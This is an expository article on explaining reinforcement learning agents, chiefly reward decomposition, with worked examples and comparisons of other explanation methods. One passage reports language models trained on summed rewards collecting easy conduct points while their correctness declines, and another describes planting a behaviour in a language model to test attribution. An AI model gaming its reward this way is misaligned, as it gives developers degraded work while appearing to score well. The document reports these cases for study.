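# Reward decomposition among the methods for explaining reinforcement learning agents

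## Learned policies and why their decisions are hard to read

Reward decomposition is a method for explaining the decisions of a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Such an agent often estimates the long-run reward of each action as a single number and takes the action with the highest number. Reward decomposition splits that number into named parts, such as fuel cost and crash penalty, so that a person can see which part determined the choice. It is one of many methods in explainable reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers from the field. Most of these methods exist because neural networks now make the estimates, and nobody can tell why an agent chose an action by looking at a network's internal weights.

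### The basic terms in a small example

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) motivates the method with a racing game in which the car swerves and an onlooker cannot tell why. This case can be worked through with a few invented numbers.

The *state* is the information the agent has at one moment, here the car's position on the track. The *actions* are the moves it can make, here swerving or driving straight on. Each action leads to a new state, sometimes partly by chance, and brings a *reward*, a number the programmer assigns to events. Crossing the finish line gives a reward of 10, hitting a barrier gives −10, and everything else gives 0. The *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action, and the goal is to learn a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Later rewards count for less, because each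 step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if two steps later.

The *Q-value* of an action puts these pieces together. It is the total discounted reward to expect from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the action itself, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on.

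If swerving earns nothing at once but leaves the car one move from the line, the Q-value of swerving is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Driving straight on is a longer route that crosses the line one move later, so its Q-value is 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The agent swerves because the Q-value of swerving is higher by 0.9.

On a second track, driving straight on is as quick as swerving, but one time in ten it makes the car hit a barrier as it crosses the line. The Q-value of driving straight on is 0.9 × (10 − 0.1 × 10), which is again 8.1, and the Q-value of swerving is still 9. The programmer therefore sees the same Q-values for both tracks, although the car swerves on the first to save time and on the second to avoid the barrier. The Q-values show which action the agent prefers and by how much, but not why, because the calculation adds the separate rewards together.

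A real agent has to estimate its Q-values from experience. In Q-learning, a standard method that Saulières sets out, the agent corrects its estimate after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. If the estimate for swerving starts at 0, α is 0.5 and the agent already values crossing the line at 10, the first correction moves the estimate to 4.5, the second to 6.75, and further ones bring it close to 9. An agent may therefore swerve because swerving is better or because its estimates are still poor, and the estimate alone doesn't show which.

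For large problems, a neural network replaces a table of estimates. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes a deep Q-network as taking the state as input and outputting the Q-values of all actions at once. The survey also covers a second family of agents, including the widely used PPO (proximal policy optimization). These agents adjust the policy directly and do not choose actions by comparing Q-values, so reward decomposition in its basic form needs extra work to apply to them.

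### Leaving a decision to learning

Two of the researchers behind reward decomposition, Martin Erwig and Alan Fern of Oregon State University, had earlier helped to develop *adaptation-based programming*, a way of writing ordinary software with some decisions left open. *Adaptation-Based Programming in Haskell* (Bauer, Erwig and colleagues, 2011) addresses a common difficulty in which programmers know what a good result looks like but not which choices lead to it. For example, a programmer writing a strategy game can recognize a high score but may be unable to specify the best move for every situation. In an adaptive program, the programmer marks the uncertain decision, lists the options and supplies an objective. The program then uses reinforcement learning over repeated runs to learn which option to choose.

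The marked spot is a *choice point*. *Faster Program Adaptation Through Reward Attribution Inference* (Bauer, Erwig and colleagues, 2012) gives a small example in which a program chooses x and y, each either 0 or 1. The source code is in effect a template for four programs. If x is 1, the program collects a reward of 1, and if x is 0, it collects y + 2. After enough runs, it learns to choose x = 0 and y = 1, which earns 3. A more practical choice in the same paper is the list length at which a merge sort should switch to insertion sort. The best cutoff depends on the data, and a program that mostly receives nearly sorted lists would learn to switch at a longer length.

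The programmer can keep as much control as is useful. *A Short Introduction to ABP* (2010), Oregon State University's tutorial for a Java version, gives the example of two wolves hunting a rabbit on a small grid. The reward is −1 for every round in which the rabbit escapes and 1,000 for catching it. After a few thousand games, the wolves needed six or seven moves on average. A programmer who noticed that the wolves must close in from opposite sides could forbid one to move right and the other to move left. With this restriction, the wolves learned faster and ended up hunting better. Industry has taken up similar ideas. *Smart Choices and the Selection Monad* (2020) describes SmartChoices and Spiral, two systems that let programmers code in terms of choices and rewards inside mainstream languages.

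Learning a policy saves the programmer from writing the decision rule, but it also leaves no rule in the source code to inspect. Someone can find the line that made a hand-written program turn left, whereas the code for a learned policy contains only a call to a learned function at the point where the agent chooses an action.

### The fruit-collecting program

Erwig, Fern and colleagues (2018) used a small game to study this problem in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*. An agent moves over a grid and tries to collect as many fruits as it can. The fruits lie in fixed places. Lightning strikes at random on every step, more often in some cells than in others. The game ends when lightning kills the agent, when the agent collects the last fruit, or after 100 steps.

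The program has one choice point, the direction of the next move. Simplified, it reads:

```
move = Adaptive([UP, DOWN, LEFT, RIGHT])   # the choice point
while the game is on:
    direction = move.choose(state)         # the learned decision
    state, reward = play(direction)        # ordinary code
    move.adapt(reward)                     # feedback for learning
```

The state includes the positions of the agent and the fruits, but not which cells are dangerous. The agent can learn this only by being in a cell when lightning strikes it, and what it learns is stored in the Q-values. Someone watching the game sees the agent walk around a cell that looks empty.

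In Erwig and colleagues' example, the network gives RIGHT the highest of its four Q-values. They point out that this explains little, since the agent may be heading for a particular fruit or avoiding lightning in the other directions, and either would give RIGHT a higher value.

Their remedy is an annotation in the code. Instead of one reward per step, the game hands back a list in which every reward carries a label: +2 with the location of the fruit, or −1 with the label for lightning. The last line of the loop changes to match:

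```
    state, rewards = play(direction)
    for kind, amount in rewards:
        move.adapt(kind, amount)
```

Each label is a *reward type*. The game has nine, one for each of eight fruit locations and one for lightning. For each type, the agent learns a separate *component value*, the part of the Q-value that comes from that type alone. An action's nine component values add up to its Q-value. The agent still picks the action with the highest Q-value, so its goal is unchanged.

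The two racetracks show what the labels bring back. With one reward type for the finish line and one for the barrier, the figures that looked identical come apart:

| Track and action | Finish line | Barrier | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long way round: swerve | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Long way round: straight on | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Barrier: swerve | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Barrier: straight on | 9 | −0.9 | 8.1 |

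These figures need careful reading. In the fruit game, a lightning strike subtracts only 1 under its own label, but it also ends the game, so the agent can't collect the remaining fruits, worth 2 each. Most of the damage can therefore appear as lower values for fruit, and a programmer who looks only at the lightning component will underestimate how much lightning matters to the decision.

### The programmer and the end user

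The annotation takes programmers little extra work, because many of them already write the reward as a sum of parts. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention the reward for the video game Dota 2, which adds up more than ten quantities, including kills, deaths and net worth. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight publications that disclosed how their reward was designed. All eight teams had written a weighted sum, then adjusted the weights or the terms by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Developers also use such sums to train language models. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of this training, gives a reward that adds points for correctness and grounding and subtracts penalties for cost and redundancy. It warns that the points for good conduct are often easier to earn than the point for a right answer, so a model collects the easier points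 while its correctness declines. An engineer who sees only the total could miss this decline for a long time.

Unlike other people who want an explanation, the programmer wrote the reward, can change it and the rest of the code, and can retrain the agent. A useful explanation for a programmer therefore points to something to change. In *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten practitioners who regularly use explanation tools and heard several accounts of explanations leading to such changes. One practitioner had a self-driving car that kept colliding with other cars in roundabouts. The explanations suggested that the agent mistook a roundabout for an intersection with missing traffic lights, so the team built a separate module for roundabouts. Another found that an agent for the game StarCraft II was attending to useless background, suspected a misleading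 reward setting, and changed the algorithm, after which it worked. These accounts are recollections and don't compare explanations with other ways of debugging, but they show the kinds of questions developers have.

An end user has a different question and fewer options. A practitioner in the same interviews described a car that keeps its speed while a pedestrian crosses ahead. The driver needs to know whether the car has predicted that no collision will happen or has simply ignored the pedestrian. The driver can brake but can't retrain the car. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish debugging, which happens before release or after a fault, from teaming, in which people work alongside the agent. They warn that an explanation designed for debugging may not help end users decide when to trust the agent.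 For example, a driver who has two seconds to take over the wheel may have no use for the nine decimal component values that may suit the fruit game's developer.

### Kinds of explanation, and faithfulness

A *local* explanation concerns one decision, and a *global* one concerns the agent's behaviour as a whole. The component values for RIGHT in one state of the fruit game are a local explanation. A policy summary, a small set of situations chosen to show how the agent generally behaves, is a global one. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) combines the two methods to provide both kinds of explanation. Someone who must approve an agent for release is unlikely to be satisfied with local explanations alone, since one sensible decision is weak evidence about the agent's later decisions.

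Explanations can also be *intrinsic*, meaning they come from the parts the agent uses to decide, or *post-hoc*, meaning a separate method produces them after training. *TREX* (2026) gives decision trees as an example of the intrinsic kind. If the policy is a short tree of yes-or-no questions about the state, the path through the tree is the explanation. A saliency map, which shows how strongly each part of the input affects a trained network's output, is post-hoc. Reward decomposition is intrinsic in the sense that the agent chooses actions by the sum of the component values. Saulières reserves "intrinsic" for policies designed to be interpretable, and by that standard the case is weaker, because an opaque network still produces each component value and people can follow only the final addition.

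The distinction matters for *faithfulness*, which is how closely an explanation matches what actually determines the agent's choice. One practitioner interviewed by Wu and colleagues had trained a decision tree to imitate a neural network that controlled units in a game. The tree's explanations of simple moves were true but useless, such as that a unit attacked because it saw an enemy. Its explanations were plainly wrong for sophisticated moves because the tree was too simple to reproduce what the network was doing. Intrinsic explanations can also fail. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that one training method produces component values that do not match the rewards the agent's own policy goes on to earn.

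An unfaithful explanation can lead a programmer to make a repair in the wrong place. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, make this point about developers who try to correct a model's errors, and add that accepted measures of faithfulness can disagree about the same explanation. They discuss explanations that name the inputs behind an output. One measure keeps only the named inputs and checks that the output stays the same, while another deletes them and checks that the output changes. Suppose that two inputs carry the same information and the explanation names one of them. Keeping that input alone preserves the output, so the explanation passes the first test. Deleting it changes nothing, because the other input remains, so the explanation fails the second. A programmer can use the first test to check whether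 the agent can manage with that one sensor, and the second to check whether removing the sensor would change the agent's behaviour.

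## Choosing an explanation by the question to be answered

Explanation methods differ because they answer different questions, just as measures of faithfulness can disagree because they check different things. Suppose a car with a learned policy brakes on a road that looks clear. The programmer may want to know what reward the agent predicted for braking, what in the camera image triggered it, or whether the car does this often. No single method answers all three questions, so it helps to sort the methods by the question they answer.

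| Question | Method | What it needs | What it returns | Scope | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why brake and not keep speed? | Reward decomposition | A reward in named parts before training starts | A component value for each action and reward type | Local | Intrinsic |
| Which inputs mattered? | Saliency map | The trained network; some versions need its internals, others only its outputs | A heat map over the input | Local | Mostly post-hoc |
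| What would have changed the choice? | Counterfactual state | The trained agent, recorded states and usually a second network that generates images | A similar state in which the agent acts differently | Local | Post-hoc |
| What does the agent do in general? | Policy summary | Q-values and a simulator | A few short clips | Global | Post-hoc |
| What does the agent do in general? | Extracted rules or decision tree | Many recorded decisions, and training for a second, simpler policy | A readable approximation of the policy | Global | Post-hoc |
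| What does the agent do in general? | Extracted state machine | A network with memory, and access to its internals | A table of memory states, actions and transitions | Global | Post-hoc |
| Which training experience lies behind the choice? | Training-data attribution | The stored training data, and often repeated retraining | The episodes that most influenced the choice | Mostly local | Post-hoc |
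| How does braking serve the goal? | Causal chain | A causal diagram, usually drawn by hand, and experience saved during training | The steps that lead from the action to the reward | Local | Disputed |

Some entries have exceptions. A decision tree that is itself the policy is intrinsic. Of the 32 saliency papers that Saulières lists, 15 use an attention mechanism, a part of the network that gives more weight to some regions of the image. Developers usually have to build this mechanism in before training.

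A method's requirements often narrow the choice before the question does. Reward decomposition needs an agent trained with a reward split into components. Someone who has a finished agent with a single reward could retrain it with a split one, but the new agent might act differently, and its component values would not explain the original agent's decisions. A policy summary works on a finished agent, but the best-known kind needs Q-values, which an agent trained with PPO does not ordinarily have.

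### Policy summaries and the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm

The obvious way to learn what an agent does in general is to watch it, but a recording may show a car stuck in traffic for an hour. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, present an algorithm that picks out the moments worth watching. It scores each state by how much the choice of action matters there, according to the agent's own Q-values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

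The maximum and minimum run over the actions available in state *s*. Amir and Amir compare missing a turn in a city, which matters little if the next turn leads to a similar arrival time, with missing a highway exit, which can cause a long delay.

Here are some invented Q-values for a driving agent:

| Situation | Accelerate | Keep speed | Brake | Best minus worst | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
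| Open road | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Pedestrian steps out | −9 | −6 | 7 | 16 | 13 |
| Close behind a slow truck | −8 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 13.1 | 0.1 |
| Traffic light turns amber | 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 |

With room for two clips, HIGHLIGHTS would show the pedestrian and the truck. The truck clip is not very informative, because the agent values braking and keeping its speed almost equally. The state scores highly only because accelerating would cause a crash. Amir and Amir acknowledge that when there are many actions, the worst may be one that no agent would ever consider. Septon and colleagues therefore used the gap between the best and second-best actions for their Pac-Man agents, which had nine actions, several of them redundant. By that measure, the second clip would show the amber light.

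The algorithm builds its summary while the simulation runs, computing I(s) at every step. Once the summary is full, a new state that scores higher than the lowest-scoring clip replaces that clip. Each clip also includes the steps around the important state, since a viewer can learn very little from one frame of a braking car. In Amir and Amir's experiments with Ms. Pac-Man, the algorithm ran 50 simulations and kept five clips. Each clip had 40 steps, including ten steps after the important state. The algorithm left at least 50 steps between clips to prevent overlaps.

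A summary of this kind can fill up with near-identical scenes. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, Amir and Amir's variant, compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary. Suppose the summary holds the pedestrian (score 16) and the amber light (score 3), and a second pedestrian scores 14. The basic algorithm drops the amber light, while HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the two pedestrians and keeps the first one and the amber light.

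In Amir and Amir's experiments, participants picked the better of two agents more often after watching HIGHLIGHTS clips than after watching random ones, but HIGHLIGHTS clips are not a representative sample of an agent's behaviour. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) point out that the measures used to select such clips favour extreme situations, where the agent risks doing very badly, and do not show how these moments fit together.

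A more serious problem for debugging is that the scores come from the agent being examined. If the agent hasn't learned to recognize a pedestrian in a dark coat, it may give all three actions about the same value, and the most dangerous scene of the drive will score close to zero. Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak agents may miss states that people would consider important, and suggest combining the scores of several agents.

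The summary could miss the car braking on a clear road in the same way. Suppose the agent values braking there at 8.1, keeping its speed at 8.0 and accelerating at 7.8. The state scores only 0.3, so it will probably never appear in the summary, however often the car brakes there.

### Extracted rules and state machines

Someone watching clips sees examples and has to guess the rule behind them. Another approach is to train a simpler policy that imitates the network and can be read directly. Saulières counts 34 papers that build such a substitute, half of which use a decision tree. The programmer records many states and the action the network chose in each, then fits a tree that predicts the action from the state. A test on a single pixel would mean nothing to a reader, so some methods for agents that see images first convert the picture into a list of objects and their positions.

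A tree small enough to read cannot match the network in every state, so VIPER, which Milani and colleagues describe, concentrates on states where a mistake would greatly reduce the expected return. It measures this loss as the value of the state minus the Q-value of the worst action. For an agent that always takes its highest-valued action, this equals the gap that HIGHLIGHTS uses.

With a tree, the programmer can look up every path that ends in braking, which isn't possible with clips. However, the tree has learned only from situations in the recorded runs, and Milani and colleagues warn that it may be unreliable in new ones. It can also miss rare faults. If unexplained stops make up less than 1% of the network's decisions, a tree that agrees with the network 99% of the time could be wrong about every one of them. A tree used as the policy from the start doesn't have to imitate a network,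 but it may perform worse. One method in Milani and colleagues' survey trains a tree with gradual tests, which suit the usual training methods for networks, and then turns them into yes-no tests, which lowers performance somewhat.

Trees of this kind use only the current state, but some agents also have a memory. A recurrent network carries information from one step to the next, so the same observation can lead to different actions. Koul, Greydanus and Fern (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, turn such a network into a *Moore machine*, which consists of a finite set of memory states, each labelled with an action, and a rule that gives the next memory state from the current one and the observation. They do this by adding components to the trained network to reduce its memory and observations to a limited number of discrete codes.

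An invented machine for the braking car might look like this:

| Memory state | Action | Next state if the road is clear | Next state if there is an object ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | Keep speed | Cruising | Stopping |
| Stopping | Brake | Checking | Stopping |
| Checking | Brake | Cruising | Stopping |

Suppose the camera detects an object for one step and then shows a clear road. The machine moves from Cruising to Stopping, then to Checking, and then back to Cruising, so the car brakes for one step on a clear road. A saliency map of the current image would not help much, because the car is braking in response to the previous one.

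Real machines are less tidy, and Milani and colleagues note that simplifying them can merge memory states with different meanings. To avoid this, *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2020) introduces a reduction that keeps the policy's key decision points. Milani and colleagues also object that researchers treat the machine as equivalent to the original agent, although the conversion changes the agent. A programmer who finds a fault in the machine should therefore check that the original network has it too.

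### Tracing a choice to training experience

A programmer who knows what an agent does may still want to know which training data led to that behavior. One way to find out is to remove part of the data and see whether the behavior disappears. *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024), a reproducibility study of a method by Deshmukh and colleagues, describes how to do this for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded episodes. A network converts each episode into a list of numbers, and the method groups similar episodes together. It then leaves out one group at a time, retrains the agent on the rest and compares its choices with the original agent's, so ten groups require training ten more agents. The most likely source of an action is a group whose removal changes the action a lot but changes the data as a whole only a little. For example, if a car brakes on clear roads,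 and retraining removes this habit only when the night drives are left out, the night drives are the likely source.

Whole episodes are a coarse unit, since one night drive may include overtaking, parking and a hard stop. In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) therefore divide episodes into shorter segments of behaviour and trace decisions to those. Single moments would be too small a unit because, according to *TREX*, an agent's decision typically results from a sequence of past experiences, whereas an ordinary classifier's output depends on individual data points.

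Attribution can also look successful when it isn't. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) used reinforcement learning to plant a behaviour with a known cause in a language model, then tested whether attribution methods could find that cause. As a control, Nautiyal ranked the training steps only by gradient size, which is roughly how strongly each step pushed the network to change. This ranking took no account of the planted behaviour, yet it did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance and matched or beat the best targeted method in two of three training runs. One attribution signal held up in all three runs, so the approach isn't hopeless, but a programmer should compare any result with a simple control like this one and repeat the comparison over several runs.

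Milani and colleagues add that no one can tell from a list of influential experiences how to change the training. They suggest combining attribution with reward decomposition to find which experiences shaped each component value. For the braking car, this could identify the drives from which the agent learned to expect a crash.

### Causal chains from action to goal

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) explains an action by giving the steps that should lead from it to the goal. The method uses an *action influence model*, a diagram of the variables in a task with arrows showing how actions affect them. A person draws the arrows. While the agent trains, the program saves its experience and fits equations that estimate how strongly each action affects each variable. To explain an action, the program follows the arrows to the variables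 that bring reward. It normally reports only the first and last links, because a full chain could overwhelm the reader.

Madumal and colleagues' main example comes from a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. The agent has built a supply depot, and someone asks why it didn't build barracks. At that moment, the agent has one depot and two barracks. The program uses its equations to estimate the conditions under which barracks would have been the best choice, and the relevant difference is that the agent would have three depots instead of one. The explanation is therefore that the agent built the depot to increase its number of depots, with the eventual goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings. Reward decomposition would compare the two actions by how much of each reward they are expected to bring, but would leave out the events that lead from the action to the reward.

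The chain describes how the game works. The program learns the equations during training, but the agent does not consult them when choosing an action and would act the same way without them. The explanation could therefore be sensible even if the agent built a depot for a poor reason. Septon and colleagues nevertheless class causal explanations as intrinsic, so the table lists their origin as disputed.

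As a partial check, Madumal and colleagues tested whether the model could predict the agent's next action. With linear equations, it was right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, 68.4% in a game about landing a spacecraft and 56.9% in a walking task with continuous movements, which the model cannot handle accurately. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Puiutta and Veith, 2020) calls this accuracy reasonable, while *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) calls it poor. Either description can be fair, depending on the task. The StarCraft version had only four actions and nine variables, so its result is weak evidence of how well the method would work in traffic.

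Another difficulty is that someone has to draw the diagram. If they leave out an arrow from shadows on the road, no explanation will mention shadows, even if shadows make the car brake. Saulières describes later methods that learn the diagram from experience, including one by Yu and colleagues that also handles continuous actions.

### Where surveys place reward decomposition

Survey authors group these methods in different ways, and reward decomposition ends up in a different place each time.

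Milani and colleagues group methods by the part of reinforcement learning that an explanation draws on. Feature importance methods explain a single action by its immediate context, and policy-level methods explain long-term behaviour. Reward decomposition explains behaviour through the reward, so they place it with causal chains and training-data attribution in a group for the learning process and the decision problem. They warn that methods in this group generally need extra information or learning during training, so developers can't add them afterwards.

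In *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) object that these groups overlap. For example, a policy written as a readable program explains both a single action and long-term behaviour. They instead sort methods by whether they make the agent's model, the reward, the state or the task understandable. This puts reward decomposition among the methods that explain the reward, alongside those that design an understandable reward from the start. Qing and colleagues think that such explanations could help researchers redesign rewards. To test whether an explanation is faithful, they suggest that the developer change the reward against the explanation and see whether performance falls rapidly.

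Saulières classifies methods first by what they explain (a policy, a sequence of events or a single action) and then by how they explain it. Reward decomposition explains a single action by its expected outcome, in the form of a reward. Causal chains belong to a related group, which explains an action by the states it should lead to. Eight of the ten papers in the reward group use reward decomposition.

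The three surveys describe reward decomposition in much the same way but differ on what readers most need to know about it, and each choice can lead a programmer into a different mistake. A programmer who follows Saulières will find the method quickly when asking about a single action, but may learn too late that the reward needed labels before training. Milani and colleagues make that requirement clear but separate the method from saliency maps, although a programmer might want to use both on the same decision.

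Component values are the agent's own estimates, so two agents with the same reward function can have different component values, and either agent's values can be wrong. The label "reward-explaining" can mislead in a different way, because it suggests that these values describe the reward function. A programmer misled by the label might reduce the crash penalty to stop the car from braking, when the fault is that the agent overestimates the danger.

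Saulières's scheme is the most convenient for choosing a method, and Milani and colleagues' is the most useful for remembering what to prepare before training. None of the schemes shows which method works best for a given question. Existing research is of limited help, because only 55 of the 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning in Saulières's survey compare their explanations with those of another method.

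### Which question to ask first about the braking car

If the developers trained the car with a split reward, the programmer should first ask why the agent preferred braking to keeping its speed. The component values are already available, and they suggest which part of the system to examine next.

In the earlier example, braking had a Q-value of 8.1 and keeping speed 8.0. Suppose the reward has types for crashes, progress and fuel. The crash and fuel components might favour braking by 0.9 and 0.1, while the progress component favours keeping speed by 0.9. The agent then expects a crash if it keeps speed, and either the programmer has overlooked a real danger or the agent is mistaken. The next step is to find out what the agent is reacting to. A saliency map may highlight a shadow on the road, and a counterfactual version of the scene without the shadow can test whether the shadow is the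 cause.

The same gap of 0.1 could also arise if the fuel value is 0.6 higher for braking, the progress value is 0.5 higher for keeping speed and the crash values are equal. The agent is then slowing down to save fuel, so the camera image is probably irrelevant and the programmer should look at the weight on fuel. If all the differences are tiny, the agent has no strong preference, and a small error in its estimates may have determined its choice. More training may then help.

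Starting with a saliency map would be less efficient. A bright patch over the shadow would not show whether the agent mistook the shadow for an obstacle or used it to judge its position in the lane. If the reason was fuel, the programmer could spend days improving the car's vision without fixing the problem.

As with lightning in the fruit game, some of the damage from a crash may appear under another reward type. If the progress component favours braking, the agent may be trying to avoid a crash even though the crash component is small. The programmer should also test the conclusion by changing the scene or the reward and running the car again, because people can feel they understand an agent when they don't. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared four explanation methods. Only one helped participants identify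 an agent's goal better than chance, and participants were generally overconfident.

Once the cause is reasonably clear, the programmer needs to know how often the fault occurs. HIGHLIGHTS would probably omit these stops because the gap between the Q-values is small. Searching the recorded drives for every time the car brakes on a clear road would be more reliable. Tracing the fault to particular training episodes can wait, since it may require many rounds of retraining.

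If the car was trained on a single reward, the programmer should start by asking what would have changed its choice. The programmer can replay the scene in a simulator, remove the shadow or change the position of the following car, and see whether the agent still brakes. This requires neither a split reward nor access to the network. Someone who has to approve the car for release should start with its general behaviour instead.

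## Training an agent to keep its reward types separate

The diagnosis of the braking car relied on component values, which an agent has to learn during training. Standard learning algorithms can produce them with a small change, but one natural way of making that change gives values that look reasonable and are wrong. A programmer who wants to use component values as explanations therefore needs to know which policy they describe.

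### Why component values add up to the Q-value

Suppose that the reward at every step is a sum of rewards of different types, and write r_c(t) for the reward of type *c* at step *t*. In symbols, the component value of an action is:

Q_c(s, a) = E[r_c(0) + γ r_c(1) + γ² r_c(2) + …]

E stands for the same expected value as in the definition of the Q-value. Adding up the component values of all types gives:

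Σ_c Q_c(s, a) = E[Σ_c r_c(0) + γ Σ_c r_c(1) + …] = E[r(0) + γ r(1) + …] = Q(s, a)

The first step uses the linearity of expectation, the rule that the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, even when the quantities depend on one another. On the racetrack with the barrier, the car could hit the barrier only while crossing the finish line, but the two components of driving straight on, 9 and −0.9, would still add up to that action's Q-value of 8.1.

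MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prove a slightly more general version in which each reward type has a weight. If the reward is Σ_c w_c r_c, the Q-value is Σ_c w_c Q_c. A programmer can therefore change the weight on fuel and recalculate the Q-values of the existing policy without retraining. The recalculated Q-values do not predict what the agent would do if retrained with the new weight, because it might learn a different policy.

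The derivation requires every component to use the same discount factor and, more importantly, the same policy. If the fuel value were calculated for a car that coasts from now on and the progress value for one that accelerates, their sum would not be the expected reward of any policy.

### Choosing the reward types

The derivation works for any split whose parts add up to the whole reward. Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* that there are infinitely many such splits. The programmer therefore has to choose one for other reasons.

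In an explanation, each reward type should mean something to the reader. Erwig and colleagues think a suitable split is often obvious to the programmer. But a split that helps an agent learn may be useless to a reader. In *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022) consider splitting rewards by size, with one channel for rewards up to 1, another for those up to 10 and a third for those up to 100. This could help an agent learn a game like Ms. Pac-Man, where a small pellet is worth 10 points and a moving banana 5,000. However, someone who asks why Ms. Pac-Man turned left learns very little from being told that turning left had the highest value in the middle channel.

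The types must also sum to the total reward. A reward that multiplies a car's speed by a score for staying in its lane therefore can't be split into a speed type and a lane type. The programmer can keep the product as one type, since MacGlashan and colleagues allow each type to be any function of the state and action. Replacing the product with a sum would make the explanation more detailed but give the agent a different goal.

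One unit of reward must be worth the same in every type. This is easy when one person writes the whole reward, but harder when a team combines parts written by different people. Simpkins and Isbell tested this in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (2019) with a simulated rabbit that must find food and avoid a wolf. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, as a separate author might have done, the agent that added up the modules' values settled at a lower score.

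The number of reward types is a compromise between readability and detail. Nine were manageable in the fruit game, where most of them were locations on a map, but robot rewards often have ten or more terms with technical names. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) groups the terms for a walking robot with an arm into three types: locomotion, manipulation and foot contact. The purpose was to improve training, but three bars are also easier to read than a dozen. However, the locomotion value combines the reward for keeping to the right speed with various penalties, which hides any conflict between them.

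Because component values add up, a programmer can train with many narrow reward types and combine them for display, but can't split a broad type without retraining. It is therefore safer to start with narrow types, as long as training still works. Juozapaitis and colleagues, for example, divided a simulated spacecraft's shaping reward into four parts for angle, leg contact, distance from the landing pad and speed. When the list of types is long, the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) selects the few that decide a particular comparison.

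### Three rules for updating a component value

After every move, the agent has to correct its estimate for each type. The three main methods use the same formula:

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α(r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′) − Q_c(s, a))

This is the Q-learning update from before, with one type's reward in place of the whole reward. The methods differ only in which next action, a′, they use.

| Method | Next action a′ | Policy that Q_c describes |
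|---|---|---|
| Hybrid reward architecture (HRA) | The best action for type *c* alone | One that pursues only type *c* |
| Decomposed SARSA | The action the agent actually takes next, exploration included | The exploring policy used in training |
| Decomposed Q-learning (drQ) | The best action for the sum of all types | The policy the agent follows once exploration stops |

In a small example, the discount factor is 0.9 and there are two reward types, gold and treasure. Action X ends the episode with treasure worth 10. Action Y leads to a second choice between gold worth 6 and treasure worth 9, and either one ends the episode. The agent can't have both, so the most it can get from Y is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. That is less than 10, so it should take X.

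HRA calculates the gold component as if the agent will take the gold after Y, which gives 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, and the treasure component as if the agent will take the treasure, which gives 8.1. It adds them and values Y at 13.5. The agent chooses Y, then takes the treasure because it is worth more than the gold, and ends up with 8.1.

drQ first asks which next action is best overall. Treasure is worth 9 and gold 6, so both components assume that the agent will take the treasure. The gold component of Y is then 0 and the treasure component 8.1. The agent compares 8.1 with 10 and takes X.

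For decomposed SARSA, the result depends on how much the agent explores. Suppose it picks a random action 20% of the time and the best one otherwise. With two options, it takes the gold 10% of the time and the treasure 90%. The gold component of Y is 0.9 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.54 and the treasure component is 0.9 × 0.9 × 9 = 7.29.

| Method | Gold component of Y | Treasure component of Y | Value of Y | Value of X | Choice |
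|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | 5.4 | 8.1 | 13.5 | 10 | Y |
| Decomposed SARSA | 0.54 | 7.29 | 7.83 | 10 | X |
| drQ | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 10 | X |

### Why HRA overestimates, and why people use it

Russell and Zimdars had already found this problem in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003). In their design, each subagent learns from its own reward, and an arbitrator picks the action with the highest total value across subagents. They showed that the combined agent behaves suboptimally if every subagent uses ordinary Q-learning, but optimally if every subagent uses SARSA. Simpkins and Isbell explain that no subagent decides the next action, so each should learn from what the whole agent does rather than from what it would have done itself.

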